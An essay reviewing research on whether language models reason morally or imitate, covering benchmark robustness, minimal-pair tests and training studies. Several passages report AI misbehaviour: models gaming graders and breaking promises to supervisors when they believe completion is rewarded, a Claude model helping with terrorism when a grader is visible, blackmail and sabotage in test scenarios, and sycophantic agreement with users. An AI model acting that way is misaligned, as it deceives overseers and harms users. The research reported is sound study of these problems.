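Addition is a useful comparison because people agree on the answers and know a method, adding column by column and carrying, that always produces them.

Language models can get sums right in a less orderly way. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes them as using a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of small rules, instead of a single procedure. The rules belong to individual *neurons*, units in the network that become active for certain inputs and then make certain tokens more likely. The researchers classified one neuron as a rule for results between 4 and 6. The numbers it promoted most were 5, 005 and 05, but 948 and 891 came next. Such an imprecise rule can produce correct answers only in combination with others.

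Rough rules can combine to give an exact answer. For 36 + 57, one rule might be that a number in the mid-thirties plus a number in the high fifties comes to between 88 and 97. Another might be that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 7 ends in 3. Only 93 satisfies both, and neither rule carries a digit. If the first rule gave a wider range, say 80 to 97, 83 would also fit, and the system could give that wrong answer, which correct column addition never would.

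Training that checks only the answer treats 93 as correct whichever method produced it. A model that used the two rules might also describe carrying if someone asked for its method, because that is how textbooks explain addition.

Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still differ in how they compute it. Let h be the amount of harm in a case and c the degree of consent, and suppose the right score for wrongness is 2h − c. Network A has one unit for harm and one for consent, and combines them to get 2h − c. Network B has one unit that computes u = h + c and another that computes v = h − c. Its output is 0.5u + 1.5v, which also equals 2h − c. No unit in B represents harm alone or consent alone, but the two networks have the same loss on any set of examples.

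The difference shows when someone alters the networks. Halving the influence of A's consent unit changes only how much consent counts. Halving the influence of v in B gives 1.25h − 0.25c, so harm also counts for less. Further training alters a network's internal numbers too, so A and B could disagree after training on the same new examples. But both networks respond to harm and consent, so an untidy internal organisation doesn't by itself make a system a facsimile.

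Accurate prediction can also come from a process that leaves out the cause. Imagine a planet that moves around its star in a circle at constant speed, covering 30 degrees a month. Its position along any fixed direction obeys a simple rule:

next position = 2 cos(30°) × current position − previous position

If the orbit has a radius of 1 and the last two positions were 0.866 and 1, the rule gives the next as 1.732 × 1 − 0.866 = 0.866, which is right. The rule can predict the planet's position indefinitely without using mass or gravity. But if the star suddenly lost half its mass, the rule would still predict the same circle, whereas Newton's laws imply that the planet would escape. A system trained only on records of undisturbed orbits would not need to learn about mass, just as a system trained only on cases where nobody consents to a lie would not need to learn about consent.

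In morality, as in arithmetic, a system can give correct answers over a wide range without using the method an observer would assume. But the analogy fails in two ways. First, a calculator can check any sum, so researchers can run millions of sums and find the ones where a patchwork of rules fails. Moral questions have no equivalent check. Second, a system that adds with rough rules isn't following the standard procedure, whereas moral competence may not require any single procedure. Sensible people rely on many rules of thumb, such as keeping promises and asking before borrowing. A large collection of small rules could amount to moral competence if the rules responded to things like harm and consent, but not if they responded to polite phrasing.

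### Scoring the answer

Preference training scores whole answers instead of single tokens. The reward depends only on the prompt and the answer, so a mechanism that weighs considerations and a mechanism that matches text receive the same reward whenever they give the same answer to a prompt. If their answers match on every prompt used in training, they receive the same total reward. Scoring the reasoning trace too would only add more text to the answer being scored.

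This kind of training can still remove some facsimiles, because when a shortcut produces an answer that raters dislike, the training makes that answer less likely. But it leaves the shortcuts whose mistakes raters miss, so the remaining facsimiles are the hardest to detect.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* how the same examples can fit opposite motives. They invented a world in which a model chooses which of five ships to send on a trading run. They first trained one model on documents about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then taught both models the task with 8,192 examples in which the most profitable ship was also the right choice under the charter.

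The researchers then tested the models on cases where the two motives would lead to choosing different ships. The first model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose profit 92% of the time. Nobody could have predicted this from the models' training examples, because either motive explained all of them.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases that favoured the opposite motive. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose profit only 46% of the time. In conversation, however, the first model discussed and endorsed the charter about as much as before. The world and its rules were fictional, and the researchers had deliberately implanted the motives, so the figures don't show how often ordinary training leaves a model's motives open. They do show that it can happen, and that talking to the model may not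 reveal which motive it has.

For mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. Moral questions have no such key, so somebody has to judge the text. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, trained models on the dilemmas from MoReBench, using the checklists that come with them. Each item on a checklist has a weight, which is positive for something a good answer should include and negative for something it should avoid. The reward is

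r = (weight of good items present / weight of all good items) − (weight of bad items present / weight of all bad items)

Suppose the good items total 10 points and the bad items total 4. An answer that earns 8 of the good points and incurs 1 of the bad points gets a reward of 8/10 − 1/4 = 0.55. An answer that mentions the patient's consent earns the points for that item whether or not consent influenced the recommendation.

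The judge in this experiment was also a language model. Because GPT-5 was too expensive to consult throughout training, Zhang and colleagues trained a much smaller model to imitate its decisions. The small judge matched GPT-5's decisions 87% of the time on practical dilemmas, but only 69% of the time on dilemmas that require reasoning within a particular moral theory. With the most effective training method, one model's score on the practical dilemmas rose from 0.37 to 0.67. The model had become much better at writing answers that satisfy a checklist, and its score would have risen whether or not it had also become better at thinking about dilemmas.

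In the examples Zhang and colleagues plotted, high-scoring moral answers were more alike than high-scoring mathematical ones, the opposite of what they had expected. There may be fewer good ways to discuss a dilemma than to solve an equation. Or the checklists may reward one style of answer, which surveys everyone's interests thoroughly and then gives cautious advice.

Something similar may explain what Kasat, Singh and colleagues found in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026). They gave six classic dilemmas to 13 models and had another model sort the explanations into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The lowest stages concern punishment and self-interest, the middle ones concern social expectations and rules, and the highest two concern abstract principles. Of more than 600 responses, 86% belonged to the highest two stages, compared with roughly 20% for people.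 The average stage also hardly changed from one dilemma to another.

Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism" and attribute it to training in which raters reward appeals to rights and universal principles. That is plausible, but their comparison doesn't isolate the cause. It had no category for models with only pretraining, and the type of later training had no significant independent effect on the stage. The dilemmas were also famous, so the models may have picked up the elevated tone from commentary on them. A uniform stage also doesn't prove that a model ignores the details of a case. A moral philosopher would probably appeal to principles in all six dilemmas too, and two answers at the same stage can recommend opposite actions.

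More importantly, some models gave high-stage explanations for choices that fitted a lower stage. Explanations and choices were fairly strongly associated across all the models, and the mismatch was smallest in the largest models trained for reasoning. But when a mismatch occurs, a rater who rewards the explanation is rewarding text that fits the choice poorly.

### Agreeing with the user

Suppose a user writes, "I lied to my coworker to spare her feelings, and I think I was right." A rater who shares this opinion will tend to think an answer is wise if it agrees, and the user has even more reason to think so if they are the rater. A rater could check an arithmetic answer and discover that it was wrong even though it agreed with the user, but has only personal judgment to check this one against. A model can therefore earn high scores by working out what the user believes and agreeing with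 it.

Agreement can spread even if nobody rewards it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied this in *reinforcement learning*, a form of training in which a model tries out answers and the higher-scoring ones become more likely. Imagine that a model gives 100 answers to questions that come with a hint from the user. Fifty agree with the hint, and 40 of those are correct. Fifty disagree, and 10 of those are correct. Now suppose one step of training multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and of each incorrect one by 0.8. The share of answers that agree becomes

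(40 × 1.2 + 10 × 0.8) / 100 = 56%

It was 50% before. The reward never mentioned the hint, but agreement went up because it tended to accompany correct answers.

Soubki and colleagues show that such changes follow George Price's equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that doesn't, and let ω be the factor by which training multiplies the answer's probability. If a trait such as agreement depends only on the prompt and the answer, its average changes by the covariance of ω and s, which is the average of ω × s minus the product of their separate averages. In the example, that is 0.56 − 1 × 0.50 = 0.06, the same six percentage points.

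They tested the equation on a small language model with about half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice sums such as (36 + 22) × 6, and each prompt included an answer that another person had supposedly suggested. Training rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The equation closely matched how this tendency grew.

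Following hints helps a model only while it can't reliably do the sums itself, so a stronger model might never learn the habit from these questions. On moral questions, even a stronger model may learn to follow the user's opinion. Most people's opinions about everyday conduct are reasonable, so raters will usually approve of an answer that agrees with the user. A more capable model has no answer key to use instead of the user's opinion, and it may be better at detecting what the user wants to hear.

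### Pleasing the grader

A model may also learn to aim for a high score from the *grader*, the process that scores its outputs in reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, such a model behaves the same as one that cares about the intended goal.

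To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while in the other these preferences were reversed. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might have recognised a test and chosen whatever it thought the testers wanted.

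Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. For a version from late in the run, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 87% of the time, while the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty broke it 9% of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of beliefs about the grader therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

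An evaluator who saw only the second copy of the late version would have seen it keep its promise about nine times out of ten, which looks like respect for promises. Most of this promise-keeping disappeared once the model believed the grader wanted something else.

Not every model trained this way behaves like o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The o3 result is strong evidence about o3's training run, but it is uncertain how common the tendency is.

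Another experiment suggests that the tendency can be limited to certain situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that encouraged cheating. In ordinary conversation the model still refused to help with a terrorist plot. Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it in the prompt that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. The refusals in ordinary conversation looked morally sound, but they depended on the absence of a grader, which has no bearing on whether it's wrong to help a terrorist.

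Developers usually correct a shortcut by adding training cases in which it fails. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences will score well on the new cases too. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to explore the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a training run consists of 10,000 tasks, split evenly among ten kinds. A habit suited to one kind can help on 1,000 tasks. If there are 1,000 kinds instead, it can help on only ten. A general strategy of working out what the grader will reward can help on all 10,000 tasks in both cases.

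The same reasoning also offers some hope, because weighing moral considerations is useful across many kinds of moral question. Variety favors both general strategies over narrow shortcuts, but it doesn't determine which of the two the model will learn. That depends partly on how common each is at the start and how often the grader rewards it. Researchers have begun to measure such pressures. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced a mathematical framework for them in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, to find out which training pressures make unwanted traits more common.

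### Training on reasons

If training a model on answers doesn't determine the basis on which it answers, an obvious remedy is to train it on the reasons as well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches at Anthropic. Their tests placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time.

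They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to act unethically in very similar situations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. They then used examples in which the assistant also discussed its ethics and values, and the rate fell to about 3%. Results were similar when every set had the same number of examples, so the amount of training data doesn't explain the difference.

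The most striking result came from training examples that looked nothing like the tests, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests and included ethical discussion. The resulting model also behaved better in a broader assessment. Memorised refusals could not easily explain why learning to advise other people improved the model's own actions.

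It is less clear whether the reasons themselves were responsible. To produce the advice, a model first drafted an answer under instructions to follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. It then rewrote the answer to fit the constitution better. When the researchers omitted the rewriting, the rate of unethical behaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The drafts were also advice about ethical dilemmas, so training on such advice wasn't enough by itself. The content or quality of the rewritten answers must have mattered a lot.

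In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) trained a small model to follow a chosen moral theory in dilemmas with two options, rewarding both its decisions and its reasoning. They used reasoning that Claude Sonnet 4 had written from each theory's point of view. On unseen dilemmas, the model's alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and by 0.450 for deontology. The score compares the theories with one another in a way that magnifies small differences, so these figures are not shares of correct decisions. The new dilemmas also came from the same collection as the training ones. The model had learned more than a list of answers, but the reward combined decisions with reasoning, so we can't tell from the gains alone how much the reasoning contributed.

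Good conduct can also generalise without special emphasis on explanations. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that it had added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and concern for human welfare to a model's usual reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder, the model improved on 44 of 53 independent tests. Training on health questions alone also improved results on tests of deception. Nobody has directly compared this method with Anthropic's, so the claim that training on reasons generalises better than training on conduct is based mainly on Anthropic's own experiments.

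The trading experiment by Baines and colleagues is less encouraging about teaching by explanation. In one version, the model read documents about all seven clauses of the charter but saw examples of only five in the final stage of training. It learned those five thoroughly. For the other two, the largest model chose correctly 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. The benefit shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

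Baines and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on cases where the charter and profit agreed. A model that had read about the charter often cited its principles in the reasoning trace, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still chose the more profitable ship.

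## Can tests of a model's answers tell reasoning from imitation?

A test helps to tell reasoning from imitation only if a facsimile is less likely to pass it than a model that reasons morally. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much it helps:

likelihood ratio = P(pass given reasoning) / P(pass given facsimile)

Suppose a model that reasons would pass a familiar question, such as the one about lying to a coworker, with probability 0.95, and a facsimile would pass it with probability 0.90. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.90 = 1.06. If an evaluator initially thinks the two are equally likely, a pass should raise the probability of reasoning from 50% to 51%. Ratios for independent questions multiply, so passing ten such questions gives a ratio of about 1.7 and raises the probability to 63%. Now suppose the probabilities for an unfamiliar question are 0.90 and 0.30. The ratio is 3, and passing that single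 question raises the probability from 50% to 75%, more than passing all ten familiar questions does.

More questions help less when one shortcut answers them all. If the right answer in three unfamiliar cases is to respect a patient's refusal, a facsimile with a 0.30 chance of having picked up that rule has the same 0.30 chance of passing all three. A model that reasons, with a 0.9 chance of passing each case, passes all three with probability 0.9³, or 0.73. That makes it only 2.4 times as likely to pass as the facsimile, compared with 3 times for a single case. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models in *Beyond Verdicts*. The largest test they found has more than 97,000 variants of the trolley problem, which may be little better at telling reasoning from imitation than a few really different cases.

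Nobody knows the true probabilities of passing a given question, and the probability for a facsimile is especially hard to estimate because many different processes count as facsimiles. A facsimile that reacts to alarming words might almost always fail a question that one trained on a discussion of the same case would almost always pass. Evaluators therefore have to decide which shortcut they suspect and write questions that a model using it would get wrong.

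### A father's donation

Haas and colleagues propose *adversarial* tests. According to UAB Reporter, they want questions that models have not seen before and cannot answer well just by predicting what people want to hear. Their example is a man who donates sperm so that his son can have a child, which would make the son the genetic half-brother of the child he raises.

A description of this case shares many words with descriptions of incest, since the case involves a father, his son's partner, sperm and a baby. But most of what makes incest wrong is missing. The donor and the mother are not blood relatives, so the child faces no added risk from inbreeding. Nobody has sex with a relative, and the adults have all agreed. Under the test's intended reading, as reported in Techedt's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, a model that rejects the donation solely because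 it is incest is probably matching patterns.

The verdict alone is a poor basis for marking answers to this question, because a thoughtful person could have doubts about the donation without mistaking it for incest. The son may find it hard to refuse his father's offer, and the grandfather may later want a say in the child's upbringing. Some people also hold that mixing the roles of father and grandfather is wrong in itself, whatever the consequences. A model that objected for one of these reasons would deserve a higher mark than one that approved because it had learned to approve whenever a case involves a clinic and a consent form.

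*Moral evaluations*, a set of slides by Moore and Gottlieb for a Stanford course, turns the example into a pair of cases. In both, a man is infertile and does not know it. In one, his father insists on having sex with the man's wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, the father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with full disclosure and everyone's explicit consent.

A system that reacted to the word "hide" or "consent" would judge these versions differently, just as a sensible person would. The versions differ in whether they involve sex, secrecy, consent and a clinic. To find out which difference a model responds to, an evaluator needs a *minimal pair*, two prompts that differ in one controlled respect. The table starts with a clinic donation that the son, his wife and his father all want, then changes one thing at a time.

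| Change to the case | What should happen to the verdict |
|---|---|
| The appointment is on a Tuesday instead of a Monday | Nothing |
| The son is called Peter instead of Paul | Nothing |
| The son believes that the donor is a stranger | The donation becomes worse |
| The wife agrees because her father-in-law would otherwise stop paying the couple's rent | The donation becomes worse |
| The father knows he has a serious inherited disease and tells nobody | The donation becomes worse |
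| The donor really is a stranger | Worries about family roles disappear, but others may remain |

The descriptions that should make the verdict worse can all be written without words like "deceive" or "coerce", so a model has to work out from the rent that the wife is under pressure.

Such a set of cases can also serve as a *confirmatory* test, which looks for the pattern of answers expected from a morally competent model. Its verdicts should change with the relevant details and stay the same when only irrelevant ones change. An evaluator needs to check both. If a model approves of every donation, its verdict never changes with the day of the week, but it also never changes when the wife is pressured. If a model changes its verdict after 80% of relevant changes and 75% of irrelevant ones, it is only slightly more sensitive to the relevant details.

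It is easier to agree on which changes to a case are morally irrelevant. People who disagree about whether a father should donate sperm to his son can still agree that it doesn't matter whether he does so on a Monday or a Tuesday. Choosing the relevant changes requires a moral view, and a detail that matters in one case may not matter in another. UAB Reporter gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but usually acceptable when planning a surprise party. OKDIARIO mentions age, the cost of a mistake and the relationship between the people involved as details to vary.

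Techedt describes another proposed test, in which a model applies biomedical ethics to one case and military rules of engagement to another. Some models do change their answers when told which kind of ethics to use. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the most on Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 everyday ethical dilemmas. But medical ethics and military law each have a large literature, so a model that imitates both well could switch between them as easily as one that reasons. The test is more informative if neither literature discusses the cases.

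### Labels, order and format

Many studies have made irrelevant changes to questions, and the models' answers have often changed. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined an experiment by Takemoto in which models chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each question described two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". Most models had seemed to share some human preferences, such as saving people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

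The program that generated the questions had not balanced the outcomes between Case 1 and Case 2. When the two groups differed in size, Case 1 spared the larger group about 75% of the time. A model that ignored the stories and always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to care about saving more lives. It would also have seemed to prefer pets to people, because Case 1 usually spared the pets.

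Labels did strongly affect the answers of one of the models, Llama 2 7B. When Oh and Demberg changed "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no usable answer, and nearly all its apparent moral preferences reversed.

Oh and Demberg then wrote balanced questions and gave four open models each question in 16 forms, varying the labels, order, punctuation and minor wording. Llama 2 7B never gave the same answer to all 16 forms of a question. Mistral 7B did so for 0.01% of the questions, Llama 3 8B for 1.28% and Llama 3.1 70B for 12.61%. Oh and Demberg conclude that these models are not capable of moral reasoning in dilemmas.

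The figures for the largest model allow a less gloomy reading. Sixteen coin tosses all match only about 0.003% of the time, so something in the stories must have influenced its answers. Oh and Demberg also took stories that differed in a single feature and compared answers to the original question and two reworded versions. Three random answers would disagree 75% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B's answers disagreed in 16% of the stories about people and pets, 22% of those about the number of lives, and 70% of those about men and women. Someone who thinks a person's sex is irrelevant has no reason to spare one group over the other and might as well choose at random, so the instability in the answers about men and women isn't a moral failing.

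But the model failed on easier questions. When the label "Case 2" came before "Case 1", its answers disagreed in 54% of the stories about people and pets. If the model were weighing lives, the numbering probably would not affect its answers so much.

If an irrelevant change, such as reordering the options, alters a model's answer, the moral features may still have influenced that answer. Suppose a model's preference is the sum of a moral part and a bias of 1 point towards whichever option comes second. If the moral part favours sparing the people by 4 points, the model will spare them in either order. If it favours one group by only half a point, the order will decide the answer. This combination of influences could also explain why Oh and Demberg found models accurate and consistent when the choice was simply between killing pedestrians and sparing them.

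Some instability in models' answers is harder to attribute to closely balanced dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in scenarios with little ambiguity. UAB Reporter quotes Haas and colleagues as saying that models gave substantially different and even opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a brief open response.

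The four models in the 16-form test date from 2023 and 2024, but order also affects newer models' answers. Between January and April 2026, Wasson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. Each question described two wrongs, such as a physical injury and an act of disloyalty, and asked which was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles, which make 21 possible pairs. The researchers used six sets of stories to illustrate these pairs and presented each set in both orders. They recorded the probability that each model gave to "1" and to "2" rather than sampling answers.

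In 36 of the 60 resulting sets, a model's choices fitted a single ranking of the seven wrongs. That is far more than chance would produce, since 21 random choices would form a ranking only 7!/2²¹, or about 0.24%, of the time. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 sets out of 12. However, the models' preferences were often slight. The choices fitted a ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 for every pair in only eight sets, six of which came from GPT-5.2.

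Reversing the order of the two stories changed the pattern of choices in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set of stories, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in the original order and as the second least bad in the reversed order. A ranking from only one order can therefore be very weak evidence. If the principles always appeared in the same sequence, a model that always chose the first story would produce a perfect ranking, and reversing the stories would reverse that ranking.

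Averaging the probabilities over all the sets made the models look much more orderly. Four of the five now had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets, and Wasson and colleagues regard it as an artifact. Averaging over the two orders of one question is reasonable because it cancels a bias towards the first or second option, but averaging over different stories is riskier because it can hide that a model judged disloyalty worse than unfairness in one story and less bad in another.

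The experiment also measured snap judgments, because Wasson and colleagues needed the answer to be the first token and so switched reasoning off. They leave open whether models would be more consistent after deliberating. People's moral judgments also depend on the order of the options.

### Finding what matters in a story

Published dilemmas usually make the moral features easy to find. They leave out incidental details such as the weather and the furniture, use verbs like "steal" and "lie", and end with a question that calls for a moral judgment. Only one of the 69 papers surveyed by Snoswell and colleagues required models to pick out the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information.

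Kilov and colleagues tested how much this help matters. In their first experiment, 590 judges compared answers to 12 published cases. The answers came from members of the public and from six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. The judges decided which answer was better at identifying the relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons, reaching a conclusion and noticing missing information. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of these.

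For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 cases from an unpublished collection, removed the morally loaded language and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 now did significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant features. The other three models did not differ from the public, and no model differed from it in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

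The reversal is real but fairly small. The estimates imply that a judge would prefer Claude's account of the relevant features to the human one about 53% of the time for the published cases and 41% for the new ones. The comparison also favored the humans, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer.

A facsimile that relied on familiar cases and loaded words would get worse in the way Claude did, but the experiment doesn't show which change was responsible, because the new cases were both unfamiliar and cluttered, and a different group of people judged them. The judges' standards are also uncertain, because they rated professional philosophers no higher than members of the public. Either philosophical training doesn't help much with such cases, or the judges couldn't recognise when it did. The results give reason to doubt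 high scores on tidy, published dilemmas, but they are weaker evidence about how the models reached their answers.

### The dispute over MoReBench

A badly designed test can also make models look worse than they are. Zhu and Lazar argue that this happened with MoReBench, which had concluded that even the best models were limited in their moral reasoning. MoReBench uses a language model to grade answers against the philosophers' checklists. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of these checklists were too specific by MoReBench's own standards. Rewriting them to meet those standards raised models' scores for the same answers by an average of 18.4 percentage points.

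Zhu and Lazar also compared the philosophers' checklists with the models' to see what each had left out. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, the models' checklists contained 5,748 items with no counterpart in the philosophers', and the philosophers' contained 2,542 with no counterpart in the models'. They had chosen these dilemmas because the philosophers seemed to have the most to add.

This makes it unlikely that the models did poorly on MoReBench because they didn't know what could matter. But a longer list is not necessarily better. The cluttered cases of Kilov and colleagues required leaving things out, and someone who lists every conceivable consideration hasn't said which ones should decide the case. GPT-5.4 was one of the judges that determined which items were unique, but it was also one of the 11 models and had the best result, with 4.4 unique items for each one that only the philosophers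 had. It may have written the best lists, but a different judge would have been more convincing.

Neither side's figures are strong evidence on the facsimile problem. Even very small models can list most of the philosophers' points, so a facsimile probably could too, and the likelihood ratio for that task is close to 1. The three leading models did score higher than the small ones at writing an analysis, at between 68 and 72%, but they could have done so by reasoning better or by writing more thoroughly.

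### Moral ventriloquism

Kasat and colleagues looked for signs of imitation in the kinds of reasons models give. They took the 86% of responses at Kohlberg's two highest stages as evidence of *moral ventriloquism*, meaning that the models sound morally mature without being so. Each model answered the dilemmas under three kinds of instruction: a plain question, a request to think step by step, and a request to answer as a moral philosopher. The kind of instruction made no significant difference to the stage of the responses.

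The models' distribution differs from the human one. About half of people's reasoning belongs to stage 4, which concerns law and social order, compared with only 10% of the models' responses. This is evidence of a facsimile only if a facsimile is more likely than a reasoner to produce such a distribution, which isn't obvious. A system that simply imitated ordinary people would appeal to law and order about as often as they do, while one that reasoned well might appeal to principles far more often than the average person. The human distribution also reflects childhood, schooling and social life, so a competent nonhuman reasoner would have no reason to match it.

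The distribution is better evidence of the style that preference training rewards than of moral reasoning, since both a reasoner and a facsimile could acquire that style. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their argument may be circular, because Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what this training rewards.

Kasat and colleagues offer Qwen3-30B Coder, a model trained mainly for programming, as a partial check. They write that it had less moral training than general-purpose models and reached lower stages, but their results table gives it an average stage of 5.33, higher than six of the other models, including the general-purpose Qwen3-32B at 5.00. Their human figures are questionable too. They cite the Moral Machine survey for these, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare. The survey recorded people's choices but not their reasons, so it can't show which stage those reasons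 belong to.

Kasat and colleagues also argue that the models ignore the content of the dilemmas, since each model's stage was so consistent across all six. Their statistic treats the dilemmas as six judges rating the models, and it is high if models that score well on one dilemma also score well on the others. It would stay just as high if every model dropped by a whole stage on the dilemma about stolen food, so it cannot show that the dilemmas made no difference. The averages for each dilemma are more informative, and they varied little, from 5.28 for stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem.

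The mismatch between high-stage reasons and lower-stage choices may be stronger evidence, because the two should agree if the stated principle produced the choice. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. But it is hard to assign a stage to a choice. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, and thought that someone at any stage could favour or oppose the theft. A mismatch is much clearer when the reason contradicts the choice, as when a model says that the wife's life matters more than property and then tells Heinz not to steal.

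Kasat and colleagues suggest a better test, in which the impressive-sounding answer is wrong. Suppose a hospital wants to publish a patient's photograph without asking her, in the name of human dignity and universal solidarity. The case for refusing is that she would be embarrassed. A model that favours elevated language should choose publication, while one that weighs consent should refuse, so a refusal would be some evidence that the model weighs consent.

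Results from Philosophy Bench are another reason not to judge models by their vocabulary, since they suggest that a model can reach sound verdicts without much talk of principles. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 models largely avoided moral language in their reasoning, yet made fewer outright mistakes than any other family, with an error rate of 12.8%. Three language models scored the answers, so the exact figure may depend on their biases.

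### What a pass and a failure show

Passing a test counts against only those facsimiles that would probably have failed it. A model that approves of the clinic donation and objects when the son has been misled is probably not reacting to words associated with incest. It may still be relying on a rule that secrets in families are bad, but then it would also object to the surprise party, where the secret is harmless. If a model passed a large and varied set of new cases, a sceptic would have to propose increasingly elaborate shortcuts to explain its answers.

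Failing can be more informative than passing. If a reasoner passes an unfamiliar question with probability 0.90 and a facsimile passes it with probability 0.30, they fail it with probabilities 0.10 and 0.70. A failure therefore divides the odds that the model is reasoning by seven, while a pass multiplies them by three.

This depends on reasoners rarely failing. Suppose an awkward format or confusing instructions make a genuine reasoner fail half the time but don't change the facsimile's chances. A failure then has a ratio of 0.50 / 0.70, or 0.71, so it is only weak evidence against reasoning. A pass is also weaker evidence than before, with a ratio of 0.50 / 0.30, or 1.7, instead of 3.

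Instability may thus be a failure of performance in a model that has some competence. An evaluator can check this, as with the wrong figure for a drug, by removing the obstacle. The evaluator can ask for the choice in words if the model confuses the labels, present the options in both orders if it favours the second, and let it reason first if it had to answer at once.

The answers may also differ from one consideration to another. A model might respond to consent in medical stories but not in business stories, where its training text mentions consent less often. A single score for moral competence would hide such differences.

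Freire and colleagues regard the failures so far as evidence against crediting current models with robust moral competence. Lazar thinks the models are much closer to at least some aspects of it than most people believe, and that sceptics should talk to the best models with reasoning switched on. These views are compatible if "robust" is read strictly. The evidence of instability is strong for small models, older models and newer models answering without reasoning. Zhu and Lazar's results show that leading models can identify much of what matters morally. Neither kind of evidence shows how a leading model with reasoning switched on would do on a large set of new minimal pairs, the test that would best distinguish reasoning from imitation.

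Failures of performance still matter to someone deciding whether to use a model. A hospital, for example, has little use for a model whose advice depends on which option comes second, even if the model has the underlying competence.

### After a test is published

An unfamiliar question can become familiar once researchers publish it, because later models may train on the question and on commentary explaining the answer. If this training raised a facsimile's chance of passing from 0.30 to 0.85, the ratio would fall from 3 to 0.90 / 0.85, or 1.06. The question would then provide no more evidence than the one about lying to a coworker. Snoswell and colleagues found that 66 of the 69 papers they examined used fixed sets of cases, which are vulnerable to this problem.

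The sperm donation case resembles one published earlier. In *If Marc is Suzanne's father, does it follow that Suzanne is his*, Cutas, Smajdor and colleagues (2024) described a study with stories about a man named Marc, who cannot produce sperm. In one story, the donor is Marc's younger brother. A model trained on this paper could have learned that donation within a family raises questions about genes and parenthood, and that people discuss it separately from incest. Since February 2026, the case of the father's donation has also appeared in *Nature*, in news reports that explain what a good answer should avoid, and in teaching materials. A new model that handles the case well may have learned how to answer from these sources.

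Evaluators can keep their questions secret, although a question sent to a company's model may end up in that company's records. They can also generate new cases for each test, as a few of the papers in the survey do. New stories that reuse an old template offer less protection, because a model can learn the template. After enough training on stories in which someone misled the son or put pressure on the wife, a model might do well on other stories of that type and still miss a kind of wrong that no evaluator had thought to include.

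## Can a model's own explanation show how it reached its verdict?

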